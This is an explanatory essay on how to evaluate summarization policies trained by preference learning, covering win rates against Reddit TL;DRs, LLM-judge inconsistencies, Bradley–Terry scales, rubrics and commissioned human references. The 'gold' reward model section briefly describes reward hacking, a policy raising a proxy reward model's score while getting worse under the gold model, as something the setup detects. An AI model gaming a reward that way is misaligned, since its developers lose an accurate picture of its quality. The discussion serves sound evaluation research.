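Comparing two policies directly doesn't show whether either is good, since both could write worse summaries than the posters did. It also requires the other policy's summaries, which many papers don't release. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 10 with five policies to 45 with ten.

If a single quality scale fits the judge's verdicts, the direct win rate should follow from the two policies' win rates against a shared opponent, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

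$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_A}{1-w_A} - \log\frac{w_B}{1-w_B}\right)$$

In the 2023 DPO paper, win rates against the TL;DRs accurately predict the result of a direct comparison. The DPO policy beat the TL;DRs 61% of the time and the PPO policy beat them 57% of the time, which implies that DPO should beat PPO 54% of the time. GPT-4, using the same concise prompt, preferred DPO in 54% of the direct comparisons.

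Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, report a less consistent result. DPO treats a narrow preference and a strong one alike. Their method, ODPO, pushes the preferred summary further ahead of the rejected one when the labelers' 7-point quality scores were further apart. They trained a six-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4 compare the summaries on 100 posts:

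| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

The average is 53.6%. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%. Even if the methods were equally good, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of five independent results would be that far from 50%.

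ODPO looks better when the baseline is the human-written summary. Its average win rate is higher than DPO's, and Amini and colleagues call the lead significant at temperatures 0 and 0.5. With one summary per post from each policy, a lead on 100 posts would have to be roughly 10 to 14 points to be significant, which predicts a direct win rate against DPO of about 60% to 64%. The 62% at temperature 0.5 fits, but the 51% at temperature 0 doesn't, though chance could explain the mismatch. The direct comparisons are better evidence for choosing between ODPO and DPO, and they show at most a small advantage for ODPO.

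### A slight advantage can win most comparisons

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found a much larger mismatch. Their method, DRDO, trains a policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences while learning from the human choices. They used Reddit TL;DR data to train policies with DRDO, DPO and e-DPO, a DPO variant that learns from several reward models. GPT-4o then judged the policies' summaries of 1,000 CNN/DM news articles.

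| | Win rate against human summaries | DRDO's predicted win rate over it | DRDO's actual win rate over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRDO | 47% | | |
| e-DPO | 46% | 52% | 78% |
| DPO | 41% | 56% | 81% |

The first column uses the paper's table, in which the human summaries win slightly more than half the time. Nath and colleagues write in the text that GPT-4o narrowly preferred the generated summaries, but that would make DPO the best of the three policies, and they conclude that DRDO is.

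Uneven quality among the human summaries could shrink the gaps in the first column, but probably not by this much. An 81% win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.4 nats, while 47% and 41% are 0.23 nats apart. Under the approximation used earlier, the quality of the human summaries would need a standard deviation of nearly 10 nats to shrink a gap of 1.4 nats to 0.23.

A more likely explanation is that policies trained from the same base model write similar summaries, so a small flaw can decide the comparison. In one example from the paper, e-DPO and DRDO both summarize a post about a musician's $3 concerts well, but e-DPO's summary ends with an apology for being unable to fulfill the request. A judge will almost always choose the version without that sentence. The same sentence may rarely change the verdict against a human summary that differs in content, length and style. OpenAI's labelers similarly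 preferred minimally edited summaries to the originals about 85% of the time.

A direct win rate of 80% between two policies shows that the judge usually prefers one, but not that its summaries are much better. Reporting both policies' win rates against a third opponent helps readers judge the size of the improvement.

GPT-4o also received the human-written summary as a guide in these direct comparisons. Although that summary wasn't one of the two being compared, it could have biased the results toward whichever policy's summaries were closer to it in content.

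### One fixed model as everyone's opponent

Chatbot benchmarks compare every model with the same strong baseline model. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and Arena-Hard, the benchmark in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, also uses a single baseline. Anyone can reuse the baseline model's saved answers, so different teams can run the same comparison if they also use the same judge and prompt.

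The main reason for using a single opponent is to reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing all pairs of the 22 models in the Arena-Hard study took 173,250 verdicts per judge, against about 16,500 with one opponent. The study also found that mid-strength opponents best reproduced the ranking from all pairs. The strongest and weakest models did worst because they win or lose too often to separate the others.

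The best baseline is therefore about as good as the models being compared, and it has to change as they improve. For one- to seven-billion-parameter policies trained on Reddit posts, summaries from the latest commercial model would probably win too often to be useful. The posters' TL;DRs were close to the ideal strength when policies beat them 40% to 60% of the time, but they are further from it now that some policies win 80% of the time. Saved summaries from a published policy of middling strength would be more informative for comparing strong policies. Checkpoints released with the 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's work could serve this purpose.

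An evaluator can check a candidate opponent with few requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how often each opponent gave informative results (different verdicts for two models) using only 10 requests and at least three models, and their estimates correlated at more than 0.86 with those from the full data. They also found that detecting a small difference takes about 930 requests instead of about 1,140 if the evaluator records whether each win was slight or clear.

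Their advice on when to use a fixed opponent applies well to papers on training methods:

- If the aim is to compare a new training method with similar existing ones, use the newly trained model as the opponent and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With two or three models, compare every pair. Three models make three pairs, which takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside opponent.
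- With more models, judge only the pairs that matter to the paper's claims, unless the paper needs a full ranking.
- For a full ranking, choose an opponent of middling strength and report how often it was informative.

Under this advice, a typical paper that tests a supervised model, PPO, DPO and a new method would need only two or three direct comparisons. It could still report win rates against the TL;DRs to allow a rough comparison with earlier work.

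### Preferences that go in circles

Using one fixed opponent assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats the opponent and the opponent beats B, then A should beat B. A judge who weighs several criteria can violate this. Suppose three summaries rank as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Concision | C | A | B |

If the judge picks the summary that is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, even though the judge prefers A when comparing the two directly.

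Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences in AlpacaEval, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this was 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and 8% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21% to 23% regardless of how close the models were. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2024 reproduction's TL;DR results, which used GPT-3.5 as the judge, although the tasks and prompts were different.

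Much of the inconsistency came from the order of the answers. With GPT-3.5, swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. Compared with picking one order at random, averaging the judgments from both orders reduced inconsistent cases by 17% to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5. Some circular preferences remained even when order made no difference, so position bias wasn't the only cause.

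Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt reduced circular preferences slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step or letting it declare ties made them more common. *ELSPR* (2025) tries to improve the judge by removing inconsistent preferences from its training data.

The inconsistencies mostly averaged out over the 805 instructions. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared all 20 of their models with each other, they found no cycles in the overall win rates (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), but they did find smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

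Small violations can still change a ranking when models are close. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept the same position in any two. This is a strict test, since a move of one place counts as a change, but papers on training methods often claim leads that small.

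### Fitting one scale to many opponents

Instead of choosing a single opponent, an evaluator can compare many pairs and fit one Bradley–Terry scale to all the results. Each policy $i$ gets a score $\theta_i$. If $W_{ij}$ is the number of times policy $i$ beat policy $j$, the best scores are those that make the observed wins most likely:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} W_{ij}\,\log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

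The posters' TL;DRs can be one of the sets of summaries compared, which links new results to older ones. OpenAI already did this in its 2020 regression, which added a term for length.

For an invented example, suppose that policies A and B and the TL;DRs all meet each other on the same number of posts. A beats the TL;DRs 60% of the time and B beats them 65% of the time, but A beats B 55% of the time. Judged only by the TL;DRs, B is better. Setting the TL;DRs' score to zero, the best fit gives A a score of about 0.55 and B about 0.48:

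| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against TL;DRs | 60% | 63% |
| B against TL;DRs | 65% | 62% |
| A against B | 55% | 52% |

The fitted scale puts A narrowly ahead because it also uses the direct comparison. The results conflict, so each fitted figure is about 3 points away from the observed one. A gap that size could easily be sampling error with 100 posts per pair, but with several thousand it would mean that no single scale describes the judge's preferences, and the evaluator should report the separate win rates.

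With more opponents, each model's score depends less on any one opponent's peculiarities. Xu, Ruis and colleagues checked this against Chatbot Arena's human ranking of 20 models, which make 190 pairs. Without length control, AlpacaEval's usual ranking ordered about 35 pairs differently from the human ranking, and the ranking based on comparing every pair ordered about 30 differently. With length control, the numbers fell to about 17 and 13. Correcting for length therefore reduced disagreement much more than using every opponent did.

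Don-Yehiya and colleagues found less benefit from comparing all pairs on Arena-Hard. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they measured agreement with the human ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking from all pairs scored 0.495, and the rankings from single opponents averaged 0.48. The single-opponent rankings were worse with fewer requests and caught up at around 600. The ranking from a poor opponent stayed far behind however many requests the researchers used, so comparing all pairs mostly protects against small samples and an unlucky choice of opponent.

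Adding one model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 comparisons between models if every pair has to be compared. Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a tournament, called SWIM, that reduces this to five by repeatedly comparing the new model with one whose score is close to the new model's current estimate. It gave nearly the same agreement with the human ranking. A Bradley–Terry scale doesn't correct a judge's biases, though. If the judge favors long summaries against every opponent, models that write them will get higher fitted scores.

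### Ratings on a fixed scale

People can also rate each summary by itself. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *HAEPO*, trained two small models on Reddit posts with their new reinforcement learning algorithm, with DPO, and with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several summaries of each post. Forty participants rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

| | HAEPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
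| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The participants also said that DPO's summaries were detailed but too long, and that they disliked GRPO's occasional profanity. A win rate doesn't give this information, although a judge's comments can.

But a 4.4 is hard to interpret. The table has no ratings of the posters' TL;DRs, so readers can't tell whether the policy wrote better summaries than the posters or the participants were generous. A 4.4 from one group of raters can't be compared with a 3.2 from another. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2020 by having its labelers rate the TL;DRs on the same 7-point scale as the models' summaries. Rating the TL;DRs takes little extra work, and it keeps the other ratings interpretable without making every conclusion depend on the TL;DRs.

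The reward for HAEPO and GRPO combined word overlap, similarity of meaning and closeness in length, most likely measured against the posters' TL;DRs. If so, Trivedi and colleagues trained those policies to resemble the TL;DRs before people rated the policies' summaries without comparing them to others.

### "Gold" reward models

A reward model scores each summary separately, so an evaluator can report a policy's average score without choosing a baseline. The evaluator should score all policies on the same posts, because scores on different posts aren't strictly comparable.

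Some experiments go further and treat one reward model as the truth. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this "gold" model takes the place of human labelers:

1. The gold model chooses between pairs of summaries.
2. Researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those choices.
3. They train the policy to raise the proxy's score.
4. The gold model judges the finished policy.

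If the policy keeps scoring higher under the proxy while doing worse under the gold model, it is exploiting the proxy's errors. Checking this repeatedly during training with human labelers would be slow and expensive. Researchers adopted gold models to make these checks practical, not because the TL;DRs are weak. The paper still reports its results as win rates.

A gold model's scores measure how well a training method satisfies that model's preferences, which may differ from people's. As the scores from three judges showed earlier, two reasonable substitutes for people can put the same policy on opposite sides of 50%. A method's benefit can also depend on the setup. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the paper's SignCert-PO beats Dr.GRPO by 50 points in the experiment with one-billion-parameter policies, but by only 1.7 points (89.0% to 87.3%) in the experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter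 policy. In the latter experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano is also the gold model, and each result comes from a single seed.

A reward model's scores are much weaker evidence if the policy learned directly from that model. Nath and colleagues also scored their policies with the reward model that the DRDO policy was trained to match. The DRDO policy scored higher than the others, but a high score from that model is partly what the training was designed to produce.

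### Rubrics that still use the reference

A language model can also grade each summary against a written rubric. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, did this to test a way of balancing two training goals, quality and conciseness. As training proceeds, their method gives more weight to whichever goal's scores still vary more, relative to their average. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,560 Reddit posts and tested it on 256 others. A version of Gemini 3 Flash scored each summary from 0 to 10 on both goals:

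| | Quality | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34 | 7.35 | 14.69 |
| GRPO | 8.71 | 9.49 | 18.20 |
| GRPO with SAW | 9.15 | 9.65 | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 | 18.80 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 | 19.07 |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalizes each goal's scores separately. The same judge and rubric produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so the increase from 14.69 to 19.07 mainly shows that the policy learned to satisfy this rubric. The scores are also close to the maximum of 20, which leaves little room to distinguish better methods.

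He and colleagues don't compare the model's summary with an opponent's, but they do give the judge the poster's TL;DR along with the post. They say they include it because the dataset has human summaries and showing them makes the scores better calibrated. The judge is instructed to identify the "core message" from the TL;DR and check whether the model's summary contains it. A quality score of 9 or 10 requires the main entities and conclusion that the TL;DR mentions, and missing one of its secondary details lowers the score to 7 or 8. A summary that is longer than the TL;DR without adding useful information gets only a 3 or 4 for conciseness.

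A weak TL;DR can distort each of these judgments. For example, the poster who had fallen for a friend asked how to forget the friend, but left that question out of the TL;DR. A model's summary that also omits the question could still get full marks for quality, because it contains everything in the TL;DR. A better summary that includes the question may gain nothing for it, and could lose points for conciseness if the judge decides the extra words aren't useful.

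Details that the poster added to the TL;DR cause the opposite problem. The 18-year-old who was unsure whether he was in a relationship wrote in his TL;DR that the feelings were "obviously mutual", which the post doesn't support. A faithful summary leaves this out and could drop to a 7 or 8 for missing a detail. A summary that includes it might lose points for inventing a fact, or might not if the judge trusts the human version.

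The rubric partly protects against weak TL;DRs. The judge also reads the post and is instructed to lower the quality score to 5 or 6 if the summary misses the post's main point, so a careful judge could notice that the TL;DR is incomplete. A weak TL;DR can raise or lower a rubric score, depending on whether the policy's summary has the same faults, but it always makes a high win rate easier to achieve. During training, the same rubric rewards the policy for including what the posters included, so the policy may learn some of their omissions.

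An evaluator can measure the distortion by having the judge score the same summaries with and without the TL;DR in the prompt. Posts with clearly defective TL;DRs are the most informative. If scores change much more on those posts than on posts with good TL;DRs, the judge is relying on the TL;DR even where it is wrong.

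## Commissioning better human summaries

The most direct way to fix weak references is to pay people to write new summaries of the same posts, using the instructions that the judges will follow. The policy's summaries are then compared with summaries written for the same task, whereas posters wrote their TL;DRs for other Reddit users.

### Commissioned summaries of Reddit posts

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues commissioned human summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They filtered the posts the way OpenAI had, and selected 31 experienced annotators through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, after reviewing samples of their work. For each post, an annotator chose between two model summaries, wrote feedback on a third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The researchers gave annotators the criteria OpenAI had used in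 2020, from essence down to style, and asked for a summary with no obvious fault.

Evaluators preferred the commissioned summaries to the posters' TL;DRs 72% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points. Length probably helped. The commissioned summaries averaged 41 tokens and the TL;DRs 32.5, and when a model produced five revisions of a summary, the project's evaluators preferred the longest to a random one 65% of the time. With the invented slope of 1.5 from the earlier worked example on length, the 72% would fall to about 64% at equal length. The slope would have to be about 4 for length to explain the whole lead.

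The researchers then tested models on 698 posts from OpenAI's test split. Evaluators read each post with five model summaries and one commissioned human summary, and ranked the six from best to worst by the same criteria. They could tie two summaries only if they found no reason to prefer one. A tie with the commissioned summary counted as half a win for the model.

All the models were versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. FeedME is a version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The paper's own method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), has FeedME revise its summaries using the annotators' feedback, then trains GPT-3 to imitate the best revisions. The strongest system generated 64 summaries of each post with the ILF model and selected the one that a reward model rated highest.

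| Source of the summaries | Win rate against commissioned summaries | Estimated win rate against TL;DRs |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5% | 43% |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's summaries | 27.3% | 49% |
| GPT-3 trained on commissioned summaries | 28.9% | 51% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 54% |
| ILF, best of 64 | 50.8% | 73% |

Scheurer and colleagues don't report how these models did against the posters' TL;DRs. The last column is an estimate that adds the commissioned summaries' own lead over the TL;DRs, 0.94 nats, to each model's result $w$:

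$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log\frac{0.72}{0.28}\right)$$

By this estimate, the three models in the middle of the table would look about as good as the posters, although they lose to a paid writer roughly 70% of the time.

An earlier version of the project offers a rough check on the 72%. In 2022, the researchers themselves preferred the posters' TL;DRs to FeedME's summaries 61% of the time. In 2023, hired evaluators preferred the commissioned summaries to FeedME's 83% of the time. Together, these figures imply that commissioned summaries should beat TL;DRs about 76% of the time, close to the direct result even though the judges and posts differed.

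The 50.8% comes from a second round of ranking, in which some of the competing summaries were different. The ILF model's summaries were the same in both rounds, but their win rate rose from 31.3% to 36.0%. The win rate of the model trained on commissioned summaries rose from 28.9% to 35.4%. The researchers attributed these increases to the change in competitors and to noise in human judgments. Even with better references, win rates from separate evaluations evidently aren't comparable. The researchers also used a temperature of 1, and the models might have done better at a lower one.

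Judges who share the same criteria can still prefer different summaries. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on 5,000 choices by the Surge annotators predicted their other choices 73% of the time, while one trained on 90,000 of OpenAI's comparisons predicted them 69% of the time. On OpenAI's test comparisons, the Surge-trained model was right 62% of the time and the OpenAI-trained model 69%. The two groups were judging different models' summaries, which could explain some of this, but references written for one group of judges may not suit another.

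### Freelance and crowd-written summaries of news

Researchers have tested the remedy more often on news. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired six freelance writers after a trial round. The writers summarized 100 articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter, with three writers per article. Half the articles came from CNN/DM and half from XSum, which uses the bold opening of each BBC story as the reference summary.

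Crowd workers rated samples of the freelancers' summaries, the original references, and summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions:

| | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

Compared only with the original references, the model seems far better than people. Compared with the freelancers, it is about level.

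Zhang and colleagues then had six annotators compare the freelancers' summaries with the model's in 100 pairs. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so to match the freelancers' average of 53 words, they asked it for 25 and got 52 on average. Overall, the annotators preferred each source equally often, but they hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.07. Some annotators consistently leaned toward the model and others toward the freelancers, so the even split partly reflects opposing tastes.

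One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study, rephrased freely when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time when judging, though these copied much more from the article. A writer who follows the judge's instructions may still not write what the judge, or even the same writer on another day, likes best.

*References Matter* (2025) used another source of human summaries, a set of 100 CNN/DM articles, each with ten new summaries written by crowd workers. The researchers measured how closely the original highlights and summaries from older and newer models resembled these ten. On measures of word overlap, the highlights scored lower than the models in nearly every case. On BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings, they scored higher than almost all the older models but lower than all four recent ones. Nobody judged the highlights directly against the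 crowd-written summaries, so the experiment measures similarity but gives no win rate.

The same paper does include human ratings for GUMSum, a collection of texts from 12 genres with five human summaries each, all written to guidelines. Three master's students rated these summaries and those written by four language models. Claude 3.5, the best model overall, equaled or slightly exceeded the human average on all four criteria, so following guidelines was not enough to make the human summaries better than the best model's.

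### Why human summaries won so clearly in 2026

The human summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* won 66% to 90% of comparisons with summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three crowd workers ranked the six summaries of each text without knowing that one was human. They also rated each summary's informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

The paper attributes earlier findings of parity partly to how people judged the summaries. A reader who gives only an overall rating may reward smooth prose and overlook missing information. In the separate ratings, the human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. But the 66% to 90% figures also come from overall rankings, so the separate ratings can't be the full explanation. They may have influenced the rankings by making the workers think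 about content first.

The researchers selected workers much more strictly than usual. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their ratings to track those of experts, and the researchers excluded workers whose ratings later diverged too far from the others'. Agreement on each of the four qualities reached an alpha of at least 0.70. A group selected to share one standard can produce a lopsided result where a more varied group would split evenly.

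The texts were also harder. They included Chinese novels, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws, and the only news task combined several articles. When language models judged the summaries of research papers on a 5-point scale, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points on the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 on the longest third. Humans led even on the shortest papers, but those are still far longer than a Reddit post.

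Most of the human summaries came with the datasets, and professionals or experts had written many of them. The researchers also commissioned 120 new ones, 24 for each dataset. The writers received the same prompt as the models, had up to two hours per text, and were not allowed to use AI. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew by 0.03 to 0.09 points on every dataset. Increases of that size could be chance with so few texts, but the human lead clearly didn't depend on the original references.

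### What carries over to Reddit

Scheurer and colleagues measured the advantage of commissioned summaries over found ones on Reddit posts, so it applies here. The large human lead in the 2026 study may not, because that study covers no social media and OpenAI's Reddit posts have at most 512 tokens, which leaves a model little text in which to miss important information. People and models came out about even on single news articles and on GUMSum's short summaries. A strong current model might well beat hired writers on Reddit posts.

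Summaries by hired writers would probably be a useful baseline for the smaller policies in papers on training methods. If the writers' lead of 0.94 nats over the TL;DRs holds with other judges, a policy that beats the TL;DRs 61% of the time would beat the writers 38% of the time. A TL;DR win rate of 70% would become 48%, and 80% would become 61%. Strong policies' win rates would move back toward 50%, where it takes fewer posts to tell the policies apart.

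A hired writer also knows only what is in the post. That rules out the unsupported details that posters add from memory, but the writer has to guess which part of the story mattered most to the poster.

### What it costs

Stiennon and colleagues said they did not collect high-quality human summaries in 2020 because of the cost. Their comparisons had already taken thousands of labeler hours and a lot of the researchers' time. However, they were considering summaries for training a supervised model, and a test set can be far smaller.

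The Surge annotators took about 195 seconds to write an ideal summary. At that speed, 1,000 summaries would take 54 hours and cost about $1,100 at $20 an hour, before fees, training and checking. New writers would probably be slower, because the Surge annotators had already worked on the same post in earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for each news summary, which took 12 to 15 minutes. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 in total, but that covered three annotation tasks on thousands of posts as well as the human evaluations.

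Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about 61 seconds to choose between two summaries, so writing a new reference takes roughly as long as three human comparisons. Evaluators can reuse that reference for every later policy. Scheurer and colleagues also released their dataset, so an evaluator may not need to commission anything at first, although models trained since 2023 may have seen it.

### When the writers use AI

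Paid writers may now have a language model write their summaries. *Edisum* (2024), a paper on generating descriptions of Wikipedia edits, cites crowd workers' use of language models as one reason for hiring master's students as raters instead.

Suppose that a policy beats real human summaries 55% of the time and summaries from a stronger language model 30% of the time. If a quarter of the "human" references secretly come from that model, the measured win rate is

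$$0.75 \times 55\% + 0.25 \times 30\% \approx 49\%$$

and a policy that writes better summaries than the hired people seems to write slightly worse ones.

Remote workers can easily ignore a ban on AI. Supervising the writers or hiring people the researchers know reduces this risk but costs more. The task can also introduce model text. The Surge annotators wrote their summaries after reading three FeedME summaries, and their instructions allowed them to reuse parts. Showing writers only the post prevents this copying.

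### Cheaper versions

Editing the existing TL;DRs may not save money, since Lai and colleagues found that freelancers took longer to edit summaries than to write them from scratch. Editing makes more sense for small repairs, such as adding a missing question. The editor should work on a random sample or on every reference, because repairing only the references that lost to a policy would bias the result against that policy.

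Rewriting an existing summary saves more time when the source is long. For *TLDR* (2020), a dataset of very short summaries of scientific papers, computer science students earned $20 an hour to turn the openings of peer reviews into summaries of 15 to 25 words. They didn't have to read the papers because the reviewers already had. A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, so skipping it saves little time, and a writer who saw only the TL;DR couldn't restore what the poster left out.

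Another option is to collect several references for each post, which costs more per post but reduces the influence of any one writer. In *References Matter*, one common version of ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to rank models as consistently as a meaning-based measure did with one. The benefit for win rates should be smaller, because a judge doesn't need the two summaries to share words. For a fixed number of new references, covering more posts usually gives a smaller error bar. Several references per post are more useful for comparing the writers. If the best writer beats the others 65% of the time, a policy that beats those same writers 55% of the time is better than their average but probably not better than the best writer.

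The cheapest option is to commission references for a small random sample of the test posts and judge the policy against both the new reference and the TL;DR. With 200 posts, the writing would take about 11 hours at the Surge annotators' speed. Suppose that the policy beats both references on 40% of the posts, only the TL;DR on 30%, and only the new reference on 8%. Its win rates are then 70% against the TL;DRs and 48% against the new references. The gap of 22 points has a standard error of

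$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 + 0.08 - 0.22^2}{200}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

so 200 posts are enough to show that the TL;DRs flatter this policy, though not to measure the effect precisely. The 48% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Subtracting the 22 points from a TL;DR win rate on thousands of posts would give a less precise estimate than the 48% itself, because the gap carries the larger error. The gap also applies only to this policy. Weak references help some policies more than others, so each policy in a comparison has to face the new references itself.
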